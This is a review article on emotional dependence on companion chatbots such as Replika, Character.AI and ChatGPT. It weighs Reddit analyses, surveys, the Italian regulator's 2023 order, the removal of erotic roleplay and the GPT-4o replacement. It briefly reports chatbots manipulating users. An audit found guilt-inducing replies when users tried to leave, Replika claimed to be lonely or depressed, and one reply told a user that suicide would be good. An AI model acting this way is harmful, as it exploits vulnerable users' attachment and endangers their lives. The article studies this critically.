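# Emotional dependence on AI companion chatbots: Replika, Character.AI and ChatGPT

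## What companion chatbots are and what counts as dependence

People are emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they feel they need it for comfort and are distressed when separated from it. Early studies described this among users of companion chatbots, which are designed for an ongoing social relationship. Researchers have since looked for it among users of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which some people also use for company. Much of the disagreement in this young field arises because researchers have used the words "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for quite different experiences.

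Much of the early research on companion chatbots is about Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017. Each user names a single character and talks to it as a friend, a confidant or a romantic partner. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of Replika users at more than 10 million by 2022 and quotes Luka's pitch to "anyone who wants a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety".

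Character.AI hosts many personas, a lot of them written by its users, so one person can move between fictional characters, invented friends and simulated partners. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reports that the platform handles 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search, and that people spend roughly four times as long with companion chatbots as with ChatGPT.

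A chatbot's product category is a poor guide to how a given person uses it. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users, found people using Replika as a writing assistant and confiding in ChatGPT. Participants formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbots had real human qualities. Emotional talk with an assistant like ChatGPT often starts by accident, during a practical task.

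### Why a bond may form

A companion chatbot replies at any hour, seldom criticises, and adapts to its user. Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users for a 2022 paper and concluded that people who are distressed and lack human company can become attached to a chatbot if they find its responses supportive. Later studies have tried to separate these factors.

The evidence linking constant availability to dependence is mixed. *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, a 2026 study of long-term users in mainland China, found that more frequent use was associated with stronger attachment (a coefficient of 0.438, where 0 would mean no relation). It interpreted the app as an attachment figure that is always present. But the survey was cross-sectional, measuring each person once, so strong attachment could just as well have caused the frequent use. *Addicted,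 attached, or just delegating*, a 2026 scoping review of research on problematic AI use, found that studies disagreed about availability but were more consistent in linking such use to users' perceptions of the chatbot, for example as warm, trustworthy or emotionally intelligent.

Validation has somewhat better support. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which feeling understood and validated tended to make people feel closer to a chatbot. Part of the case for personalisation rests on a comparison with an older chatbot, Mitsuku. Laestadius and colleagues point out that its users failed to make friends with it because it was predictable and had no shared history with them. However, in the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk,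 Davidson and colleagues, 2025), access to a user's earlier conversations did not make a chatbot more engaging or likeable.

Companies that earn money from engagement also have a reason to make it harder for users to leave. Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that studies digital business, describes an audit of five major companion platforms. When users signalled that they were about to go, the chatbots on all five used what researcher Julian De Freitas calls emotional manipulation tactics, such as replies that made the user feel guilty.

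### How many people use chatbots for company

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the previous year, 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), while 5% used AI designed for companionship. The 68% must be a share of the 33%, since it is the larger figure, and the 5% presumably is too. Younger people were more likely to have used AI in this way, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others. All participants had volunteered for a study that involved talking to a chatbot, which may raise the estimates slightly.

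*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a similar proportion, but among adults who used generative AI rather than all adults. Nearly a third of these users had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health, as had almost half of those in severe psychological distress. A person who once asked how to handle stress may be counted the same as one who talks to a chatbot every night.

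In 2026, 49% of US adults used chatbots for any purpose, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the past week (*Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). Both figures measure general use, so they don't show how many people treat a chatbot as a companion. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship.

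Rainie and Anderson also found that 39% of users felt they were growing overly dependent on these models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. This is a worry about losing a skill, and people can have that worry without feeling anything for the chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure emotional dependence.

### Terms and scales

In most of this research, attachment means an emotional bond with a particular chatbot, which may or may not be harmful. Classical attachment theory has a stricter definition. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) lists the four functions of a full attachment bond: the person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it.

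A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they have a bond with it and feel that they need it. Problematic use refers to behaviour, specifically excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of the user's life. Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated, so a person may see people every day and still be lonely.

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured four of these separately in their 2025 trial of ChatGPT.

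| What they measured | Scale | What participants report | Mean near the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale (1 to 4) | How often they lack companionship, or feel that people are around them but not with them | 2.22 |
| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale (0 to 5) | How many relatives and friends they see or hear from at least once a month | 3.23 |
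| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, adapted to chatbots (1 to 5) | Distress at separation from the chatbot; a sense of needing it | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (1 to 5) | Excessive or compulsive use, and its bad consequences | 1.20 |

The two chatbot scores were taken at the end of the first week of use, and both are close to the lowest possible value. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. Any change in dependence that the trial detected was therefore mostly among people with very little dependence, far below the addictive dependence and "pathological bonding" that Fang and colleagues place at the severe end.

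Kirk and colleagues divided the ground differently. Their core measure of attachment was separation distress, which they approximated by how sad participants felt each week when conversations ended. In the MIT trial, distress at separation counts towards emotional dependence. So the same sadness raises a participant's attachment score in one trial and would raise the dependence score in the other, and a reader who compares the two by their labels will go wrong. Kirk and colleagues had three further markers:

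- perceived understanding, or feeling connected to the AI and understood by it;
- reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions but also acting on its advice or using its information;
- self-disclosure, or feeling comfortable sharing personal information.

A newer instrument, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, comes from five studies with 1,259 participants. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an October 2026 editorial, describes its three parts as emotional closeness, social substitution (turning to AI in place of people) and normative regard (treating the AI with respect or moral consideration). Social substitution is an odd thing to include in a measure of attachment, because someone can be close to a chatbot without giving up human contact. Whether chatbots displace human contact is a separate empirical question.

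Scales built on addiction research have a different weakness. Many adapt questionnaires about smartphones or social media and include items on craving, withdrawal and loss of other interests. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that such items may confound emotional with functional dependence. A student who does all coursework with ChatGPT and panics during an outage might score high without any emotional bond to it. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, five of eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence used an addiction framework even though they were examining something closer to attachment.

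### Replika users on Reddit

The early account of dependence came from users' own descriptions. In April 2021, Laestadius and colleagues searched r/Replika, a Reddit forum for users of the app, for posts containing mental health terms such as "lonely", "therapist", "panic attack" and "suicidal". After removing duplicate, empty and irrelevant posts, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021.

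The researchers used grounded theory, in which categories are built from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. Two of them first labelled 90 posts incident by incident. From those labels they developed more general codes, eventually over 70, which one researcher applied to every post. Before each weekly meeting, two others independently coded a further 20 posts, and the group discussed differences until it agreed.

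Emotional dependence became the central category. It covered people who kept up their relationship with Replika despite describing how it harmed their mental health. This is a stricter definition than the MIT questionnaire's, which is based on feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being separated from it.

Unlike a smartphone habit, the pattern involved role-taking, meaning that users adopted the chatbot's supposed point of view and put its apparent needs alongside or above their own. Replika encouraged this by telling users that it was lonely and had missed them, and sometimes that it was depressed. One user felt guilty about not talking to the chatbot enough and imagined her waiting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" at having "raised" a depressed Replika through too much negative talk, and could not delete it because it was a best friend. Many of these users felt obligated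 to Replika even though they knew perfectly well that it was software.

The same posts also describe benefits. Several people who had been suicidal wrote that talking to Replika had helped them significantly, and one called it a "lifeline". Some thought it had improved their social skills. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they downloaded the app. Laestadius and colleagues argue that the chatbot could do harm partly because it met a need, since a person with nobody else to talk to is more vulnerable when its replies are cruel or the company changes the product. In one exchange, a user asked whether it would be good if they killed themselves, and Replika answered that it would. In late 2020, more than two years before the better-known removal of Replika's erotic roleplay, Luka moved some free features into a paid subscription, and some users who could not afford it wrote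 of self-harm.

Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, but these counts do not give a rate of harm among Replika users, because the search terms selected for distress and people who post on a forum may differ from those who never do. Most posts also describe a single point in time, which makes it hard to tell what came first. The study shows that this form of dependence exists and describes it in detail, but it does not establish how common it is.

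### The objection from addiction research

Some addiction researchers doubt that stronger labels such as "addiction" and "attachment" fit. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction", for which researchers had already produced at least four scales, and recalled earlier moral panics over new technologies. In a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots, ten of them peer-reviewed. They concluded that people do form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but that the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

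They applied a strict standard. Dolan explains that attachment requires the four functions of the classical theory, while problematic use means losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real harm. Going to a chatbot for reassurance does not qualify by itself. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Feeling supported does not establish attachment, because people also get support from acquaintances they could easily do without.

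The review is limited because it interprets a small, non-exhaustive set of studies and does not pool their results. The records of the original search had not survived, so the authors verified their selection afterwards, dropping two sources and adding one. The finding that 12 studies have not demonstrated attachment also does not show that attachment is absent. Still, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review from September 2026, reached the compatible conclusion that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion chatbots as a clinical disorder.

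Even if the review is right, it can still be true that people form bonds with chatbots, which the review accepts. It can also be true that some users feel they need a chatbot and suffer when they lose it, because people can report these feelings without meeting the definition of any disorder. The MIT dependence score can still be used to measure those feelings. The review also doesn't rule out the guilt described in the Reddit posts, or grief over a changed or deleted companion.

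Estimates of how many people are "addicted" are unsupported if they rest only on high questionnaire scores or long hours of use. Claims that depend on the full theory of attachment are also unsupported. One example is the claim that a chatbot gives its user a secure base for life outside the conversation, which none of the markers in the trial by Kirk and colleagues tests for.

Problematic use is the hardest to identify. Some of the Replika users on Reddit kept using it despite distress, which is one of the strict signs, but a single post can rarely show whether someone had lost control of their use or neglected the rest of their life. Researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly to find out. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes one such test, which would examine whether being unable to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes predicts lasting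 distress or trouble in daily life, beyond what general dependence on AI predicts. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome.

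## Replika in 2023: the Italian order, the removed feature and users' grief

In February 2023 Luka removed erotic roleplay (ERP), the sexual conversation feature, from Replika without warning. Many users wrote about the change as if someone had left them or died. Because an outside event had changed the companion, researchers could treat the removal as a natural experiment and compare what users wrote before and after.

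### What the Italian order required

The president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had just issued an urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), instructing Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika users in Italy. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante found that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and that it did not block people who later said they were under age.

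The regulator based its order on privacy grounds. Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data, so the regulator could hardly tell what legal basis it had. Luka could not rely on a contract, because children in Italy cannot enter into contracts of this kind.

One ground for the order relates to dependence. Luka advertised Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety. The Garante reasoned, without citing research, that a product that affects people's moods could increase the risk to those who were already vulnerable.

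The restriction applied as soon as Luka received the order, and Luka had 20 days to report what it had done and answer the allegations. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) incorrectly describes the order as giving Luka 20 days to comply. The Garante did not tell Luka to remove ERP, in Italy or anywhere else.

### What Luka chose to do

Luka satisfied the order by blocking Replika throughout Italy, so Italian users lost their companions. Luka made its own decision to remove erotic roleplay in the rest of the world. But the timing makes it plausible that the order prompted this decision, and De Freitas and colleagues describe it as a response to the order.

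After the change, Replikas that had always played along with sexual messages answered them with "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last. On Reddit and Discord, some wrote that they were "in crisis", and others described heartbreak or sexual rejection. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Even people on the free version, which had never included erotic roleplay, complained that their Replika's personality had changed.

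Artem Rodichev, Luka's former head of AI, told Reuters in March 2023 that the company emphasized sexual content after seeing that it sold subscriptions. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, disputed this and said the company had never promised adult content. Users needed a subscription, at $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life, to make their Replika a partner or spouse. Luka later told the Italian regulator that all adult content was behind a paywall, which it presented as a way of protecting minors. These facts support Rodichev's claim that sexual content brought in revenue, but they don't establish what Luka intended.

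On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their original Replikas, including erotic roleplay. A week later it described a similar arrangement to the regulator as a safeguard, saying it had limited sexual conversations to users active on 1 February. In June it promised that, if the service reopened in Italy, it would offer a free version there and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content, using the payment card as an additional age check.

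### The fine and Replika's status in Italy

On 22 June 2023, the authority conditionally suspended its block. Luka had to show Italian users an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, and stop rejected minors from trying again with a different date of birth. It also had to submit plans for keeping under-18s out and for letting users report inappropriate replies.

Luka did not respond when the Garante notified it of the alleged violations in February 2024. In its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that as of 2 February 2023 Luka had no age checks, an inadequate privacy policy and no identified legal basis for its various uses of personal data. It dropped another charge, about children's consent, because Luka did not offer the service to minors. The age checks Luka later added were still easy to defeat. A child could register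 with a false birth date and later enter the real one without losing access, and the 24-hour wait after a failed attempt did not work in a browser's incognito mode. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the remaining problems.

The published text of the decision omits the €5 million fine, which appears in the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025. In the same release, the Garante announced a separate inquiry into how Luka had developed and trained the language model behind Replika. It asked what data Luka had used, how the company had assessed the risks and whether it had anonymised the data.

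Luka challenged the decision in court, and in May 2026 the regulator's website still listed the appeal as pending. The fine may be overturned, as a Rome court annulled the same authority's €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, recorded that it had suspended its block on Replika in June 2023, and the published text of its 2025 decision contains an order to comply but no new ban. Secondary accounts nevertheless disagree about whether the app is still banned. *Italy's DPA reaffirms ban on Replika over AI and children's privacy concerns*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, treats the 2025 decision as a renewed ban. *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard news article (Boles, 2026), also describes the app as still banned.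 The regulator's documents do not support either description. The decision does not record whether Luka ever reopened the service to Italians, so an Italian user may still be unable to open the app for reasons unrelated to a ban.

The decision is also weak evidence about dependence, because the Garante ruled on data protection and made no finding that Replika had caused its users to depend on it. The Garante did mention foreign press reports of self-harm associated with the chatbot when it weighed how serious the missing age checks were.

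### How close users felt to Replika

In the first of five studies in their working paper, De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 people recruited from Reddit forums about Replika. Participants rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, on whether they could count on the other party when things went wrong, how satisfied they were with the relationship, and how close it was. They rated closeness by choosing among seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees.

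Replika scored higher than a close friend on all three measures, and only a close family member scored higher. But these were unusual users. Most (72%) paid for a monthly subscription, and 37% regarded their Replika as a partner. They also felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which De Freitas and colleagues took as a sign that the users might be more reclusive than average. Replika's high score relative to friends could therefore reflect weak friendships as well as a strong bond with the chatbot. The survey can't show whether the chatbot had weakened those friendships.

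For the second study, Luka's chief executive helped the researchers recruit 120 users through Replika's official Reddit and Discord communities. Participants imagined that various things would cease to exist, including their Replika, a pet, a car, and their favourite app and brand. They then rated how disappointed and frustrated they would be and, separately, whether they would mourn and find less meaning in life.

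On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Only the pet scored higher than Replika. But users expected to be about as disappointed at losing a favourite app as at losing Replika (both 75). This is some of the better evidence that their feelings for Replika went beyond those for a useful product, since a general dislike of losing things would have raised mourning and disappointment alike. Still, the losses were hypothetical, and people often predict their feelings badly.

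### What users wrote before and after the removal

For the third study, De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit, written in January and February 2023. They split the posts at 3 February and used one language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and another to label its main emotion.

After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Part of the increase came from users posting more overall, as total posts quadrupled from 93 to 374 a day. But the negative share also rose, from roughly a quarter of posts to more than a third, and stayed high for most of the month.

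The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points around 3 February 2023. The researchers compared this with the period around the same date in 2022, when the share fell by one point, and around another Replika update in June 2023, when it fell by four. So neither the time of year nor users' usual reaction to updates explains the rise.

The kind of distress is less clear. Sadness was the most common emotion after the removal, at 43 posts a day, but it was not significantly more common than anger, at 30. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the model had labelled sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, sadness about changes to the Replika in 60, and sadness about losing it completely in 40.

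Posts containing terms from a mental health dictionary, such as "PTSD" or "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. That increase is worrying, but posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321 over the same period, and were about five times as common by the end of it. Some users may have wanted both a refund and their companion back.

De Freitas and colleagues compared posts rather than tracking individual users, and the people posting in February were not necessarily those who had posted in January. The removal may have prompted upset users who rarely posted to write, while contented users stayed quiet. The jump in the share of negative posts therefore doesn't show that the average user's mood declined by the same amount. The researchers acknowledged that this study could not establish causation, and they turned to experiments.

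### Offering the old companion back

For their fourth study, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 320 users of various companion apps through the survey platform Prolific. These users were less committed than the Reddit users, with 55% seeing their companion as a friend and 77% having no subscription. The researchers randomly assigned each user to imagine an update that either left their companion the same or made it turn cold and reject attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could return to the companion as it was before the update.

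| Imagined update | Mourning without the option to return | Mourning with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

Because participants were randomly assigned to read different versions, the coldness must have caused the difference in their answers. The option to return helped only partly, since users whose companion had turned cold still expected to mourn more than those whose companion had not changed. When nothing had changed, the option made things slightly worse. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it may have made people suspect a hidden difference.

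The researchers attribute the mourning to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the updated companion is no longer the same individual. Participants who read about the cold companion agreed more strongly that its identity had changed, and this perception statistically accounted for much of the mourning. The researchers had planned to test whether the option to return softened mourning after users perceived a loss of identity. They changed the model when the data suggested that the option made users less likely to perceive such a loss in the first place, so that part of the explanation needs an independent test.

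A fifth study, with 302 companion app users, examined reactions to improvements. Expected mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It rose to 40 when the companion could talk to thousands more people and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last companion was technically more capable.

The experiments show that an imagined change causes people to expect grief. The working paper sometimes implies that a real change damages mental health, but the experiments do not show this, because participants in the fourth study answered questions about mourning, the value of the product and the companion's identity, not about their own mental health.

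### From Replika to GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people had been using in ChatGPT, with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering. This gave De Freitas and colleagues a second natural experiment, this time with a general-purpose assistant. In 2026 they published an analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each of the two changes.

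According to Boles, negative sentiment rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's update and from 20% to 33% after ChatGPT's. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed attachment-related loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Because these last two percentages cover only posts that expressed loss, they are not rates of mental health problems among all users.

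The share of Replika posts that were negative before the update is lower in this analysis than in the working paper, whose daily averages imply about 25%. In both, the share rose to around 38% afterwards. The size of the increase evidently depends on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

The larger shift for Replika fits with its focus on intimate relationships, as Boles points out. But the two events also differed in other ways that could have contributed. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Luka gave no warning and removed a specific feature that people had paid for.

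Another study looked at 1,482 posts from #Keep4o, the campaign by users who wanted GPT-4o back. It emphasised that people objected both to losing something they loved and to a company taking it away without asking them. Attachment and lack of choice are compatible explanations, and the fourth Replika experiment can't distinguish between them because the option to return restores both the user's choice and the old companion. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the choice while keeping the companion's behaviour constant.

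### What grief can and cannot show

Neither natural experiment shows how the typical user reacted. People who post on a forum about a chatbot are likely to be heavy users, and De Freitas told Boles that he would expect them to react more extremely than the average person. He also predicted that average users would be affected to some degree. A word such as "depressed" in a post is also no substitute for a clinical assessment.

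Some users were grieving, and many others were probably just annoyed, but the posts don't allow a reliable count of either group. The refund posts show that money mattered. However, most of the sad posts that the researchers read were about changes to a particular companion. In the survey on imagined loss, Replika also stood out for mourning, even in comparisons where it did not stand out for disappointment.

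Even real grief does not show that the relationship had been harming the user, because people grieve most for what they value. The same Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their chatbot, which does not mean that their pets were bad for them. In February 2023, a user whose companion had eased their loneliness for two years might have written the same post as a user who had given up their friends for it. "Attachment to an AI is not problematic per se," De Freitas told Boles, adding that it can give people a sense of security and support. The danger, in his view, is that it exposes them to whatever the company decides to do next.

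Distress at separation is one part of emotional dependence, so users' distress after the removal is good evidence that some had become dependent in that sense. To find out whether the dependence was already harming them, researchers would need to know how these users were sleeping, working and getting on with others before the companion changed. The Reddit archive provides only limited evidence about this. Joy was more common than sadness or anger in posts from the month before the removal, which suggests that misery was not widespread on the forums. But in posts that Laestadius and colleagues had collected earlier from the same community, some users described harm long before Luka removed the feature.

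## Surveys, chat records and individual cases from Character.AI and Replika

Surveys can fill some of the gaps in the Reddit evidence, because researchers can ask users about their friends, mood and daily habits. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users, 237 of whom also donated chat records. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

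### Who did worse on Character.AI, and who did better

The researchers used Prolific to recruit US adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three of its chatbots. About half had used it for more than a year, and 59.5% were in a romantic relationship. Participants rated six aspects of their well-being from 1 to 7: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. The researchers averaged these ratings to get each participant's well-being score.

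Few participants said they came mainly for companionship, but many described their chatbots as friends or partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured companionship in three ways and examined how each related to well-being, controlling for how intensely people used the platform.

| Measure of companionship | How common it was | Association with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use (one choice out of four) | 11.8% of participants | −0.48 |
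| Participants' own descriptions of the relationship | 51.0% of participants | −0.32 |
| Share of donated chat sessions that involved companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 |

The first coefficient corresponds to roughly half a point on the seven-point scale. In the donated chat sessions, users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% and took part in romantic roleplay in 68.0%. These records are harder to interpret because a love story between two invented characters can look much like a user confiding in a simulated partner, and because donors chose which conversations to share.

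More intense use in general was associated with higher well-being, by about 0.27 points for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of intensity. This may be partly because the intensity scale covers not only time spent and the number of chatbots a person confides in, but also whether the person is proud to tell others about using them. Someone who enjoys Character.AI as a hobby and is otherwise doing well could easily score high. The association did not appear in the analysis of donated chats.

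Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intense users. The gap between companionship users and everyone else widened with intensity because everyone else did better. Among people with other motives, well-being was higher by 0.30 for each standard deviation of intensity. Among those who came mainly for companionship, intense users were about as well off as occasional ones (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 per standard deviation).

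The pattern for self-disclosure was more worrying. Among people who came for companionship, well-being was about 0.30 lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to share personal information with chatbots, while for others the association was slightly positive. This may be partly because people in distress have more distress to disclose. In the donated chats, conversations with a lot of disclosure often dealt with emotional distress (60.8%) and sometimes with suicidal thoughts (18.0%). Both patterns also depend on the roughly 133 people who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Neither was statistically significant when the researchers instead used participants' own descriptions to identify companionship users.

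People with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, and they disclosed more to them. They also had much lower well-being. Chatbot companionship did not appear to make up for having fewer confidants, since its association with well-being was about the same regardless of how many a person had.

Intense use, whatever its purpose, was most positively associated with well-being among people with small social networks. The coefficients imply that well-being rose by 0.36 per standard deviation of intensity for someone whose network was one standard deviation below average, and by 0.14 for someone whose network was one standard deviation above. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of friendship. It could equally mean that chatbots do more for people who have few friends. Stanford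 University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* reports that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being, which is hard to reconcile with these coefficients. It also reports that such users felt lonelier after seeking support from chatbots, but the researchers surveyed each person only once and could not have observed such a change.

### From chatbot use to less human contact

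According to the displacement hypothesis, time with a chatbot replaces time with people, which makes users lonelier. The rival stimulation hypothesis is that chatbots help people form or improve human relationships, for example by giving them practice.

To look for displacement, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Of those 439, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number describing their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Those who had used the platform more intensely at the start used it more for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how many had come for companionship. This fits the idea that some people form these relationships gradually, without setting out to.

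The researchers proposed a path from sustained use to lower well-being:

1. People who used chatbots more intensely at the first survey also did so at the second (a coefficient of 0.43).
2. People who used them more intensely at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17).
3. People who spent more time with others in person had higher well-being (about 0.14).

Multiplying the last two coefficients gives an indirect effect of chatbot use through in-person contact of about −0.02. The researchers got the same figure when they measured companionship or self-disclosure instead of intensity. A separate calculation linked use at the first survey to later well-being through continued use and gave indirect effects of −0.02 to −0.03.

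These effects are statistically significant but very small. A person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would score a few hundredths of a point lower on the seven-point well-being scale. A few people could still have withdrawn from their friends almost completely without changing the average much, but the study does not identify such a group.

The coefficients do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the association between chatbot use and well-being. After the researchers accounted for in-person contact, the remaining association was −0.05 to −0.06, two to three times the indirect effect. It was not statistically significant, but that does not show that in-person contact explained the original association.

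The direction is also uncertain, because the researchers measured chatbot use, in-person contact and well-being together at the second survey and had not asked about in-person contact at the first. A participant who moved to a new city between the surveys might have seen fewer people, felt worse and then turned to a chatbot for company, which would also fit the proposed path. Depression could produce the same pattern. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey, which rules out some explanations based on initial unhappiness. But once they accounted for current use, earlier use had no significant association with later well-being. They also simulated chatbot use at points between the surveys, and the association weakened as they gave more weight to the first survey.

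The dropout rate was 62.9%, largely because many participants had left Prolific. At the start, those who returned had been less happy and had used chatbots less intensely than those who dropped out. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this doesn't show that satisfaction declined, because less happy people were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't fully account for differences they didn't measure.

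### Whether loneliness comes first

A study with more surveys can better establish the order of events. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for a year. At least one of its four surveys was completed by 2,149 people, and 979 completed all of them, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company, so many of these people were probably very different from devoted Replika users.

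Participants who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. Those who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Loneliness may therefore be both a cause and an effect of using chatbots socially.

The second half of that finding held only for emotional isolation, which the researchers measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would barely change it. That is plausible, but the effect on isolation might also be a weak or chance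 result that a more reliable measure did not confirm. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions.

The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Evidence for the first appeared on both of Folk and Dunn's measures and agrees with the Stanford finding about small networks. Neither study randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, so an unmeasured change in their lives could still have caused both the loneliness and the use. Folk and Dunn did ask about breakups, relocations and other major events, but these did not predict more chatbot use.

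Dunn considers these results compatible with studies in which people felt better right after talking to a chatbot. She told the association that "just because chatbots make you feel good in the moment" does not mean they are good for people over the long term. Another of her 2026 studies offers some support for stimulation. Participants who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it with the person concerned than participants who used AI for something irrelevant.

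### Students who said Replika had kept them alive

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for over a month. The researchers invited them by email from a list of the app's users. On a standard scale, 43% were severely or very severely lonely. The researchers coded the students' written answers and found that 63.3% reported at least one positive outcome. About half of all participants valued Replika as a friend or companion, 18.1% described something like therapy, and 23.6% credited it with changes in their lives, such as handling stress better in a relationship.

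Thirty students (3%) wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One thought Replika was "almost certainly" the only reason they had not taken their own life on at least one occasion. The paper's abstract refers to suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), but its results describe attempts that did not happen. Preventing either would be very important, if Replika was the cause.

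Thirty unprompted statements like these are hard to dismiss, and other students may have had the same experience without mentioning it. But the statements can't establish how many lives Replika saved, or whether it saved more than it endangered. Students who had died could not answer the survey, and those who had quit the app within a month were ineligible. There was also no comparison group of similar students without Replika, some of whom would also have come through a crisis. The Reddit posts showed that Replika could reply dangerously to suicidal users, and a survey of people who kept using the app is unlikely to capture any resulting harm.

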